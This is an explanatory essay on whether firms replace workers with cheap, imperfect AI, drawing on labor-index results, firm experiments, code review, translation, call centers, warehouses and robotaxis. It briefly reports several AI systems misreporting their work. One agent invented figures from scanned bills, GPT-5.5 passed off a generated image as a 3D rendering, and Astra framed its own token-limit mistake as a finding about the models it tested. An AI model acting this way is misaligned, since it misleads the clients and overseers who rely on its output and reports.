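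They also tried showing an agent how people had done a task. One agent had made up numbers instead of reading the scanned bills. With the human workflow as a guide, it opened the bills one at a time, read them, and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. This didn't help with the missing files, presumably because the agent had identified that it needed to find them but couldn't operate the file system well enough.

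The July round of the Remote Labor Index divided the work among AIs. A "critic" agent opened the worker agent's files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because worker agents tend to overrate their own output. That makes sense given how agents failed when the index was new. Of the failed projects, 35.7 percent were incomplete and 17.6 percent had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and a critic can catch many of these problems without artistic judgment. The most common problem, at 45.6 percent, was amateurish quality, which is harder for a critic to fix.

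An AI critic is less reliable when it has to decide whether the work is finished. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about the same share of older models' work as people did. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8 percent, while people passed 8.33 percent. People passed only 15 of GPT-5.5's projects, so at least 28 of the 43 that the judge passed, or 65 percent, weren't good enough.

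One reason is that judging takes the same skills as doing the work. When a client wanted a rendering of the 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and see that it is crude and untextured. This weakens the idea that many mediocre attempts and a filter can replace a skilled worker, because on this kind of work the filter is mediocre too. The judge could still reduce the number of projects a person has to review, from all 240 to the 43 it passed.

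A proper test would give one strong model and a group of cheap ones the same budget, projects and human judges. The index scores can't show which approach does better, because the Center for AI Safety allowed $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. It plans to study the effect of spending separately. The two approaches also overlap in practice. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, so the strongest model may be the one that divides up the work.

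### Did agents get cheaper or better?

Low cost was not enough for agents to take over much of this work in 2025. OpenHands cost less than a tenth as much as the freelancers, yet on the Remote Labor Index the best agent could replace the professional on only 6 of 240 projects. Over the following year that number rose to 99, but the models that reached it were not especially cheap. The spending limit per project rose from $30 in the first round to $150 for Fable 5. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

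By the break-even formula, an agent that spends $150 on a $633 project has to succeed 24 percent of the time to be worth trying, even if checking costs nothing. If checking costs 27 percent of the project's price, it has to succeed 51 percent of the time. Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent is too low in both cases. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 percent, if it spends as much, is high enough only when checking is cheap. This calculation overstates the agent's cost, because $150 was a limit and most projects finished below it. It also assumes that the client tries the agent on every project, though a sensible client would use it only for the kinds of project it does well.

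For whole projects, then, the record fits rising skill much better than the spread of cheap, weak systems. But the index could hardly have shown anything else, because it counts a draft that a designer could finish in an hour as a failure, just like an empty folder. Its measure of cost savings also treats a failed project as saving nothing. If weak agents had let freelancers work twice as fast, the automation rate wouldn't have changed. The freelancers who used AI for single steps and did the rest of the work themselves are a small piece of evidence that something like this was already happening in 2025.

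Firms also don't always need the strongest model. Anthropic itself recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, even though it scores half as much as Fable 5.2 on the index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. But these are choices between AIs, and a firm that picks the weaker model for a task both do well isn't using AI that is worse than people at that task.

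Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its own work well enough to take it over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye still considered every task a failure, because they would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented this as a key finding about those models. Someone would have had to understand the experiment to spot the mistake.

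Epoch did hand over one task to AI, making basic charts, and removed it from the test. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate this step. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over other tasks one by one as it reaches the standard for each, which is almost exactly the rival hypothesis. But some first tries still fail, and charts are among the easiest work in the office to check, since anyone who knows the data can see within seconds whether one is acceptable.

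## What happens when firms redesign work around AI?

Epoch tested the models on tasks its staff already did, without changing the tasks, so its results can't show what a firm would gain by redesigning tasks to suit the models. To measure that gain, researchers have to compare firms that reorganize with similar firms that have the same AI but don't reorganize, and very few have managed to.

### Showing founders how others reorganized

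*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) provides the best evidence, from a randomized experiment with 515 startups in an online program for founders at the business school INSEAD. According to Buteau's summary, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, every startup got about $25,000 in credits and tools from AI companies and a three-hour technical class each week. The two groups differed only in a weekly one-hour workshop. Founders of 260 startups learned standard material on entrepreneurship, such as how to describe their customers, while founders of the other 255 studied companies that had reorganized around AI. One of these companies had automated all eight steps of collecting the money its clients were owed, and another built several prototypes at once.

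| Outcome after about ten weeks | Effect of the reorganization workshops |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (2.7 per startup) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher (11 points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labor | No change |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. The two groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts, uses that people think of without help. So firms with good tools and good technical training can still miss where AI would help them most, and a few hours of examples can partly correct this.

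The revenue figure is the least reliable. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a small number of very successful startups probably account for much of the difference. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan the researchers registered as the program began, lists revenue and demand for capital as secondary outcomes. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of the startup's progress, and whether it still existed six months later. The working paper came out in March 2026, before the six months had passed.

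According to the registered plan, the workshops both gave founders examples of reorganization and explicitly encouraged them to apply AI across the firm. Some of the effect may therefore come from using AI more, whether or not the founders reorganized anything. Founders also reported their own uses of AI, and being told to look for such uses gave them a reason to report more. Two reviewers independently checked each entry and flagged duplicates, but the blogger thinkingaides noticed in *The Mapping Problem* that drafting an application to an accelerator had counted as a use of AI.

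Kim and colleagues measured how much work the startups got done, not its quality. The same blogger points to a startup that replaced a part-time designer with AI and another that had an agent plan clinical trials, apparently with no expert to check the plans. Mistakes in such work could easily take more than ten weeks to surface.

Some of the startups reorganized work around AI, as the argument about cheap AI predicts. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services company that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff as a series of AI modules. Nobody compared the modules' work with the staff's, so we don't know whether the AI was worse. Startups are also the easiest place to try this, since a founder can reorganize a tiny company over a weekend.

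### Redesign inside large companies

Most randomized trials of AI at work add the tool without changing anything else. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), for example, covers seven uses of AI at an online retailer that kept prices, other inputs and the broader workflow the same. Trials like this measure what AI adds to an existing workflow, but two recent experiments changed the workflow.

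Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service at Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Workers had answered every inquiry that a simple chatbot couldn't resolve. In the new process, an AI agent took the most standardized chats, and a worker supervised it while answering the other chats by hand. Monitoring software passed a chat to the worker when it detected trouble, and the worker could also step in earlier. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to the new process for 17 days.

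In Alibaba's experiment, the average time on chats that suited AI fell by 16.8 percent, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. But they rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. When the AI finished a chat without help, it took about 65 percent less time than a person, and its rating was 0.86 points lower. Alibaba was therefore using AI that its customers considered worse than people. It extended the system to all the workers the day after the experiment ended, so it can't have waited for a full analysis.

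The AI finished 35 percent of its chats alone. In another 44 percent, the software detected a problem the AI couldn't handle and transferred the chat to a worker. Customers rated these chats about as highly as ones that people had handled throughout, but the transferred chats took 19 percent longer. Results were worst in the 9 percent of chats that the software transferred only after the customer became frustrated. These took 41 percent longer, their ratings were 0.93 points lower, and the workers who took over wrote less and offered fewer solutions. The researchers matched each of these chats with a similar one from the old process, but a chat that goes wrong is probably harder in ways that matching misses, so the figures may exaggerate the damage.

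The time saved across all chats was only 3.2 percent, because fewer than 6 percent of them suited the AI. Chats that did not involve the AI also got 1.8 percent faster, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher. Workers who had fewer chats to answer themselves switched away from each one less often. If both kinds of chat had taken about equally long before, the faster chats without AI account for more than half of the total time saved. This is the focus mechanism that Gans and Goldfarb describe, and it is a benefit of giving AI part of the work while keeping the workers.

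The other experiment, reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), had 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap work in pairs to write a one-page plan. Everyone could use Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The second group produced far fewer documents, and their documents were worse.

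We can learn little about the prescribed method from this experiment, because few people followed it. Of the 165 participants whom Farach and colleagues could classify, 77 never managed to meet and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. The pairs assigned that method also worked in the afternoon, while the others worked in the morning. The experiment does show how a redesign can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI.

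### A company that ordered twice the output

Programmers have adopted AI more deeply than almost anyone else, and their software records every step of their work. A programmer usually submits work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

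The announcement itself changed very little. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and then grew with use. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months. By that method, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came for all developers at once in early 2026 and may have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI, so the true effect is between 1.5 and 2.1 times.

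Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The tools were also cheap. Even after a twentyfold rise, spending on the main tool was $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. It gave much of the reviewing to AI and later approved some changes automatically.

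| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in pull requests, these shares mean that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. So the company met its target without making careful human review any faster, and almost everything beyond what the reviewers could handle went through with a click or with no human review.

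In GDPval, the need for review limited how much AI could save, and this company raised that limit by reviewing less. The share of changes that programmers had to undo did not rise. Programmers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, who say these measures could miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. However, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) finds that programmers later rewrite more of the code that agents write than of the code people write. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers who responded reported more pull requests to review and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers.

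The gain also varied with the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories that the company had created since 2022. In older ones it rose by 12 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, a company that wants more from its AI may have to rebuild the code the AI works on. Nobody in the study had done that for the older code.

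### Where the extra code goes

A merged pull request still isn't a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They measured output at each stage, from lines of code to finished releases. A developer who took up all three generations of AI tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone) produced:

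| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The top rows partly reflect the wordiness of AI-written code. At the stages further down, people have to decide which changes belong together, review and test them, and prepare a version for users, so extra code waits until they can get to it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all.

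To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that a stage depends equally on the code *X* that arrives and the human effort *H* spent on it. Its output is then:

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code while people work as before raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent. The real process has several such stages in a row, and each reduces the remaining gain. A firm could avoid this by giving AI some of the later work, as the company with the twofold target did when it automated review.

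Producing more may also not lead customers to use more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that since the middle of 2025, new apps have appeared much faster on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat faster on Google Play, and at about the same pace on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

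This counts against the claim that low cost makes up for low quality, since people have limited time for apps even when the apps are free. But the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where cheap, mediocre code is most useful. For example, a clumsy program that saves a warehouse manager an hour a week would not show up in any app store.

### Are the gains late or small?

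Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why reorganizing can make a firm look less productive at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year, and it takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign the process. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because the statistics don't include the value of the improved process in output. If the firm produces 120 units the next year, measured productivity rises by a third, but part of that rise is the return on the uncounted redesign work. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

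*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in American manufacturing, using data collected with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI built up more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Their productivity and profits fell at first, and the gains came later. The study mostly covers physical processes, and its data predate the current generation of AI. Brynjolfsson is an author of both the study and the theory.

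The dip may be shallower in office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, points out that electrification often required rebuilding a plant, while workers with AI agents can try out a new workflow at little cost. The startups in the INSEAD experiment fit this pattern, since they were ahead within about ten weeks.

Researchers disagree about why gains from AI coding tools grow over time. He et al. found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three major model releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang credit better models more than learning. They found that gains among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch shrank and leveled off under two versions of the underlying model, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He et al. had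 only 36 developers who still worked without AI after the last release, so their comparison could easily have missed a similar effect.

If the gains come from learning and reorganizing, firms are finding ways to make do with imperfect AI. If they come from each new model, firms are mostly waiting for AI to get better, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

Better evidence could show whether the gains from reorganization are late or just small. If they are late, firms that started earlier should be ahead of others using the same models on the same date, and their lead should grow. He and colleagues report a similar comparison for individual developers. Three months after developers started using AI, their average gain was 1.32 times. It was 1.27 times after six months and 1.41 times after nine. That is nearly flat, but it covers only nine months at one company, and heavy users gained far more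 than the average.

The J-curve also requires hidden investment now, and firms that buy subscriptions but give nobody time to redesign the work aren't making any. If firms were clearing their bottlenecks, releases should be catching up with commits. In the GitHub data, autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, while the agents that work alongside programmers raised commits by 109 percent and releases by 20 percent. So a smaller share of the gain in commits reached releases with the better tool. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed developers for only 30 weeks, which may be too short for their teams to change how they release software.

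A firm's gains could also be delayed for a reason the J-curve leaves out. In the chaining model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues, gains stay small until AI is reliable enough for one check to cover several steps. But anyone who says the gains are delayed should also say when they expect them, because otherwise any disappointing result can be explained as the bottom of the J.

### What surveys of firms measure

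Most surveys of AI in business cover money and access, which are easier to report than changes in how people work. In Madrona's *Enterprise AI Report* (2026), 74 percent of large companies planned to expand their AI budgets over the next year, and 45 percent had a separate budget for AI. Madrona is a venture capital firm with a stake in the results, but even a neutral survey with these questions couldn't distinguish a company that had redesigned its billing department from one that had only bought chatbots for its employees.

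Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. Farach and colleagues cite 2024 surveys in which more than 70 percent of office workers had access to generative AI tools, but only 20 to 30 percent reported using them regularly and productively. A survey of redesign would probably be even less reliable, because managers can look up what their company spends but have to judge whether a workflow is new. Executives who have promised shareholders a transformation have a reason to say that it is.

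Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, study startups through their product descriptions and job postings rather than by asking them. Startups built around AI had smaller teams and hierarchies about half a level flatter than other startups, but comparable valuations, which implies more value per employee. They find that these startups keep their teams small mainly by building AI into the product they sell, beyond adding AI tools to existing work. However, founders who build around AI may differ from other founders in many ways, and valuations partly reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI.

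*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) describes a better measure that would record, among other things, how people handle unfamiliar cases, bad outputs and system failures, and how long they spend checking. Without this, a firm can look more productive because the work has moved to someone whose time nobody tracks. Carroll Wright's agents did something similar in the 1890s, when they listed and timed every step of the work. The closest modern equivalent is the record that He and colleagues used, which shows who wrote and who reviewed each change, but it covers only one company. That company measured its success by merged pull requests per engineer, which showed the doubling but didn't track the reviews.

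## Where has AI replaced workers this way?

Most of the firms in those studies used AI to get more out of their existing staff. Some translation agencies, call centers, warehouses and taxi companies have reorganized the work so that it needs fewer people, or lower-paid ones. These cases support the argument about cheap AI only if the AI was still worse than the workers at the time.

### Translation

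Agencies that supply subtitles used to send a program to a freelancer, who translated it from scratch. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies now have a machine translate the script and pay the freelancer to correct the result, which the trade calls machine translation post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in that field had cut their rates per word by about half.

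The agency pays $1.50 for checking and repair, 30 percent of the old $5 price. That is close to the 27 percent of working time that review took in GDPval, but we can't tell from the price how long the work takes. If correcting a minute of video takes 30 percent as long as translating it, the translator's hourly pay is unchanged and the whole saving comes from using less labor. If it takes 60 percent as long, hourly pay halves. Of the $3.50 the agency saves, $2 then comes from using less labor and $1.50 from paying the translator less per hour.

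Translators say that careful correction is slow. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that it is two or three times harder than translating, because the translator has to question both texts at once. The lower rate also pushes people to hurry, which makes errors easier to miss. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled people take their place. The finished text may be worse because both the first draft and the checking are worse, though nobody seems to have measured this.

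In 2025, the economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated how Google Translate affected translators' jobs by comparing 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released it as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. To check that the app was responsible, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs, and placebo tests, which look for the same effect where there should be none. Better machine translation also lowered employers' demand for every foreign language they examined, including Spanish, Chinese and German. Frey estimates that it led to about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been.

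The wider figures fit this. The number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose steeply until around 2010, then grew very slowly, and has fallen in the last five years. Their share of all American jobs is now almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical pay is below the average for the whole economy for the first time. These data leave out freelancers, who probably fared worse. New translation projects on the big online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

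Early signs were more reassuring. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) found that translation apps hadn't reduced job postings for language professionals, and concluded that translators were using AI to get more done. But postings might have been higher without the apps, and the study came only five months after ChatGPT's release, too early to see much of its effect.

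Translation is probably the best case for the argument. In the 2010s, Google Translate was worse than a professional, yet it reduced demand for professionals. Some of this required no redesign, since a small exporter who pastes an email into a free app is simply accepting a worse translation. Post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's translation, does redesign the work. It follows the pattern of Infante's publisher, who first pays for review and later drops it. The Financial Times reports that more companies are now dropping post-editing because they are increasingly satisfied with machine translation alone.

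The number of translators grew more slowly while the machines were clearly worse than people, and fell after the machines had become much better. The rival hypothesis would also predict that order. The evidence that AI worse than people can replace workers comes mainly from the slowdown.

### Customer service

In customer service, companies have an AI answer first, or take the kinds of request it handles well, and pass the rest to a person. In Alibaba's experiment, chats the AI finished took 65 percent less time, while chats the software handed over took 19 percent more. At those rates, the average chat gets shorter if the AI finishes more than about 23 percent of the chats it starts. Handovers after a customer became frustrated added 41 percent, and at that rate the AI has to finish about 39 percent. A poor AI can therefore be worth using if it quickly hands over the requests it can't handle.

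Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by a quarter.

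In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant, though, and AI's share of the work continued to grow. In November 2025 Klarna said that the AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

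Klarna's original claim about satisfaction may still have been true. The AI got the simple requests and people got the difficult ones, so their average ratings are weak evidence of which would do better on the same request. The figure of 700 agents was calculated from the volume of chats and is not a count of people who lost their jobs. Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside firms, so any job losses would mostly have been at those firms.

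Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller change in August 2025. It had announced 45 redundancies after introducing a voice bot that it said had cut calls by about 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank apologized, admitted it still needed the roles, and let the staff stay. Its managers had misjudged how much work the bot had removed, which would be a mistake however good the bot was.

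Employment data are a better guide to the whole industry than news stories, which cover reversals like these but miss companies that quietly stop replacing people who leave. Global call center employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

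In middle-income countries, call center employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. This makes AI a more likely cause than a general slump, though it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centers. Of the call center workers there who moved to other jobs, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

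The Philippines, one of the largest providers of call center work, seems to contradict this. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), contact centers and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing about 3.7 percent to 1.68 million.

Both figures can be right. The Philippine count includes other outsourced office work as well as calls, and it ends in 2025, while the global decline was steepest in the most recent quarter. Companies in rich countries may also be cutting their own call centers and sending the harder requests abroad, which would lower global employment while raising Philippine employment.

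AI may even help move work offshore. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily once language is less of a barrier. Sanas, a Californian startup, sells software that makes offshore workers' accents easier for American callers to understand. Its co-founder says this has created thousands of jobs in India, according to eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What's left for human agents?*, though Sanas and eSkill both have products to sell. In this use, AI makes a cheaper worker a better substitute for an expensive one, and a person still does the job.

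AI also helps the agents who remain. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped support workers solve 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. This could lead to more jobs or fewer, depending on how much more service customers buy when it gets cheaper. The Philippine industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, and its best case is now 2.14 million. The lower figure may reflect AI, the American proposals to discourage offshoring, or more realistic planning.

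People still answer the requests that the AI fails to resolve, or that a company thinks too important to leave to it. Alibaba used AI that its customers rated below its staff, and Klarna did too, according to its chief executive, so customer service has examples of companies reorganizing work around cheap AI that is worse than people. But a global fall of 5.3 percent in almost three years is small compared with the loss of operators' jobs to dial telephones.

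### Warehouses

Amazon has greatly expanded on the early warehouse robots that Autor described, which carried racks of goods to people. In mid-2025 the company said it had deployed its millionth robot and used robots at more than 300 sites. At the time, it employed about 1.5 million people, and people still did most of the grasping.

Robots have since begun to take over some of that too. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robotic arm with a sense of touch that shelves and retrieves items. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items in its warehouses, at speeds comparable to those of its staff. When Vulcan can't move an item, it calls for a person. Customer service uses the same arrangement, with machines handling easy cases and people handling hard ones. It works in the warehouse partly because a failed grasp is obvious at once.

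Amazon hired a great many people while it automated. It had about 230,000 employees at the end of 2015, and although some later employees came through acquisitions, most of the increase came from growth in its own business. The robots meant that Amazon hired fewer people than it otherwise would have. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027 and more than 600,000 by 2033. According to the documents, Amazon's most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have without the new machines. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view and left out its other hiring plans.

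Warehouse companies announced 21,355 job cuts from January to November 2026, 77 percent fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). This drop is weak evidence of whether robots are replacing workers, because warehouses have high turnover and can shrink their staff by hiring fewer people.

Customers get the same goods, often sooner, but the work may have become harder. In 2020 the investigative outlet Reveal found from Amazon's own records that serious injuries were about 50 percent more common in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. Amazon disputed the comparison. Workers who no longer walk between shelves can pick many more items an hour, but they repeat the same movements each time.

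Warehouses show how far a company can redesign a workplace to suit machines, but they are poor evidence that a worse machine can replace people because it is cheaper. Motorized carts move heavy racks better than people do, and Amazon was slow to automate grasping, which robots did worse. Amazon claims that its Vulcan robot roughly matches people on the share of items it handles.

### Robotaxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in areas it has mapped and tested in advance. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas in the United States (Herger 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Within a week in October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It had 4,000 vehicles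 that month and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September, its cars completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

When a driverless Waymo car can't handle a situation on its own, it sends a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a course of action. The car's software then decides whether to follow the suggestion. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. That is one worker for about 43 cars, compared with one for 15 to 20 at Cruise in 2023, and less than two minutes of remote work per ride.

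If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, four million miles would take 200,000 hours of driving, the weekly work of 5,000 full-time drivers. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers. The labor saved is less than the difference, because people also clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars. Hubbard also finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and a human-driven service might drive fewer empty miles.

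Waymo's figures show how many remote workers help its cars, but not how often. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven self-driving companies, says that all seven refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. It also finds that half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas, including some in the Philippines. So a small part of the American taxi driver's job has become something like call center work.

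Remote help can also fail. In one case examined by federal investigators, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, and 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point during the day. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, and some cars stood still in the street. One person can look after 43 cars only if the cars don't all need help at the same time.

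The fleet is still much too small to show up in national employment figures. The best data on its driving come from Waymo itself, which has long reported fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports new company figures in which this advantage has not shrunk as the service has grown.

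Robotaxis are mostly a case of AI that became as good as workers before replacing them. Waymo's cars are still less general than a human driver, who can rent a car in an unfamiliar city and drive it. Waymo made up for this by choosing where the cars go and keeping people on call. Its success supports the claim that firms can automate work with AI that is less general than people, but it isn't evidence that they can do so with AI that does the work worse.

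### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Four industries can't tell us how common any of this is. The most quoted national figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, which counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld reports 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of them, an increase of 160 percent, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Combining the two gives:

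| Announced job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer blames AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| Any other reason | about 1,116,000 | about 550,000 |

Some employers have probably relabeled ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs, but nearly half of the fall in other cuts came from government, which had made very large cuts in 2025.

The reasons employers give for job cuts are weak evidence of what AI is doing. The count covers planned cuts, not people who have left. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. AI is also a flattering explanation, because a company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or is losing customers, looks better to investors if it says it is becoming more efficient. And a company can cut staff because of AI without giving AI their work, for example to free up money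 for data centers.

The monthly numbers also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI didn't become that much more useful in a month, so a few large announcements must account for most of the change. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". That could mean AI is spreading to more kinds of work, or just that more kinds of companies are using it to explain cuts.

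The count can also be too low. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) uses it to estimate lost wages and notes that it includes only companies that attribute their layoffs to AI. Some firms may avoid doing so because it upsets customers and staff. Either way, the count is small compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or fire in an ordinary month. They blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 a month in 2026.

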